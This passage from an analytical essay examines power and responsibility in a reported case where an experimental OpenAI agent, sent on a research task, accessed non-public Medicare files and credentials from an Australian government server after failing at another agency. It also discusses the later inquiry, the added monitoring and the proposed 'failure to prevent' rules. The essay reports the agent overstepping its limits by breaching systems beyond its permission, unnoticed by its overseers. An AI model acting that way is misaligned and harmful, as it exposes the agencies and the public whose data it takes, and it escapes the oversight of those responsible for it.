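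Dahl's measure captures little of this. The agent took files from a server without getting any person to do anything. It did lead staff at Services Australia to investigate and close the hole, but only after they heard from OpenAI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's email. The agent was in the position of the head of sales and OpenAI in that of the president, because OpenAI decided whether the agency would hear about the breach. If OpenAI had said nothing, the agent's M over the agency's staff might have been close to zero, even though it would have taken the same files.

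Morriss's account fits the case better. The agent showed that it could obtain the files by doing so, after trying and failing to get non-public data from another health agency. OpenAI could have prevented this by keeping the experimental model off the internet or running it with more safeguards. But nobody who might have stopped the agent noticed what it was doing that morning, and it had obtained the files long before August.

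The amount OpenAI was spending to look for similar incidents shows how far its ableness had fallen behind its abilities. Information Age reports that the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records, using about 7,000 processors and relying partly on its own AI models. So OpenAI's power to correct its agents depended partly on other AI systems reading the records properly. Its knowledge was also still changing. In the September email, it told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, it released a public statement that, by IT-Online's account, listed credentials among what the model had retrieved.

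OpenAI has since become better at noticing what its models do. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. The alarm did not prevent another hack, but the monitoring allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about it within 48 hours, compared with the 83 days between the Medicare breach and the email.

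Lukes would find OpenAI powerful here even though it didn't intend the breach, because it chose to run the model without the full safeguards and could have checked the records sooner. To call the agent powerful too, he would need to know whether it could have recognised that the files were off limits and stopped at the published figures. He would also ask how much the breach affected anyone's interests. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach's direct implications minor, so on Lukes's account OpenAI may have exercised little power over Australians in June. People worried instead about how much power OpenAI might hold over them, given what such an agent could do on a website with more sensitive records.

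Australia's parliament looked to OpenAI to answer for the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and sent Kwon, who began with an apology. Kwon said the company had delayed telling anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and because its staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter to raise with other technical staff. He conceded that this was not good enough.

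In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes discuss President Bush's speech after Hurricane Katrina, in which he said he was "responsible for the problem, and for the solution". Lukes asks what Bush was acknowledging, since he gave no account of what he and his officials could have foreseen when they failed to act. A similar question applies to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which promises to "take accountability" by helping Australia to develop ways of disclosing such incidents. Kwon's testimony went further because the committee could ask him why the company had waited. The agent could also have written an apology, but it couldn't have promised to monitor the next model or to telephone a minister.

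### Blaming the agent and overlooking it

OpenAI was running the software on a task the company had set, without all the usual safeguards. News reports nevertheless called it a "rogue" agent, which suggests that it had escaped from people who were otherwise in control. If every failure of this kind is blamed on a rogue agent, companies may find it easier to avoid questions about their own decisions. Lukes makes the same complaint about powerful people who blame the system.

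In this case the word didn't excuse anyone. The opening sentence of The Straits Times's report attributes the hacking to a rogue agent and the apology to OpenAI, and readers had no trouble accepting both. It is a mistake to stop asking questions once the agent has been named.

People can also make the opposite mistake of naming only the makers. An investigator who looked up what OpenAI had told the agent to do would find a question about spending on skin medicines, which doesn't explain the hack. To understand it, she would have to examine what the agent chose between receiving the question and answering it. At the housing office, an auditor who read only the company's standing instructions would find no mention of handwriting. He might conclude that all applicants are treated equally, while elderly tenants kept waiting for their money.

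Blaming only the agent is probably the more tempting mistake, because companies and officials gain from it. It is also the more serious one if the aim is to compensate people or punish somebody, since the agent has no money and a fine would mean nothing to it. But a parliament can correct this mistake by making companies liable, whatever anyone believes about the agent's power. Passing a law would not reveal how an agent sorts a queue, so overlooking the agent may do more lasting harm to a tenant who wants to know why her money hasn't come.

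Since the hearing, Australia has drawn up plans intended to avoid both mistakes. On 10 November the government said it had accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that AI companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models "go rogue" and open the models to evaluation. The government also plans a dedicated regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. These are still plans, and the government expects to bring its national AI standards to parliament in 2027. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI.

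The review suggests a new "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company that is responsible for developing a model that "engages in harmful conduct" if the company fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This wording attributes the conduct to the model and the failure to the company, so a court wouldn't have to choose between them. It is also close to Lukes's view, because a company that could have taken reasonable steps could have acted otherwise. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, added the condition about knowledge when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

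Burke's comparison with a gun fits the company's duty better than it fits the agent. Unlike a gun, the agent could look for another target, and it got into a second website after failing to get the data from the first. Reasonable steps would therefore have to include monitoring such a system after it starts work as well as checking it beforehand. The deployer is often best placed to do this monitoring. As Information Age describes it, though, the offence would cover the company that developed the housing agent but not the city office that left it with permission to close files.
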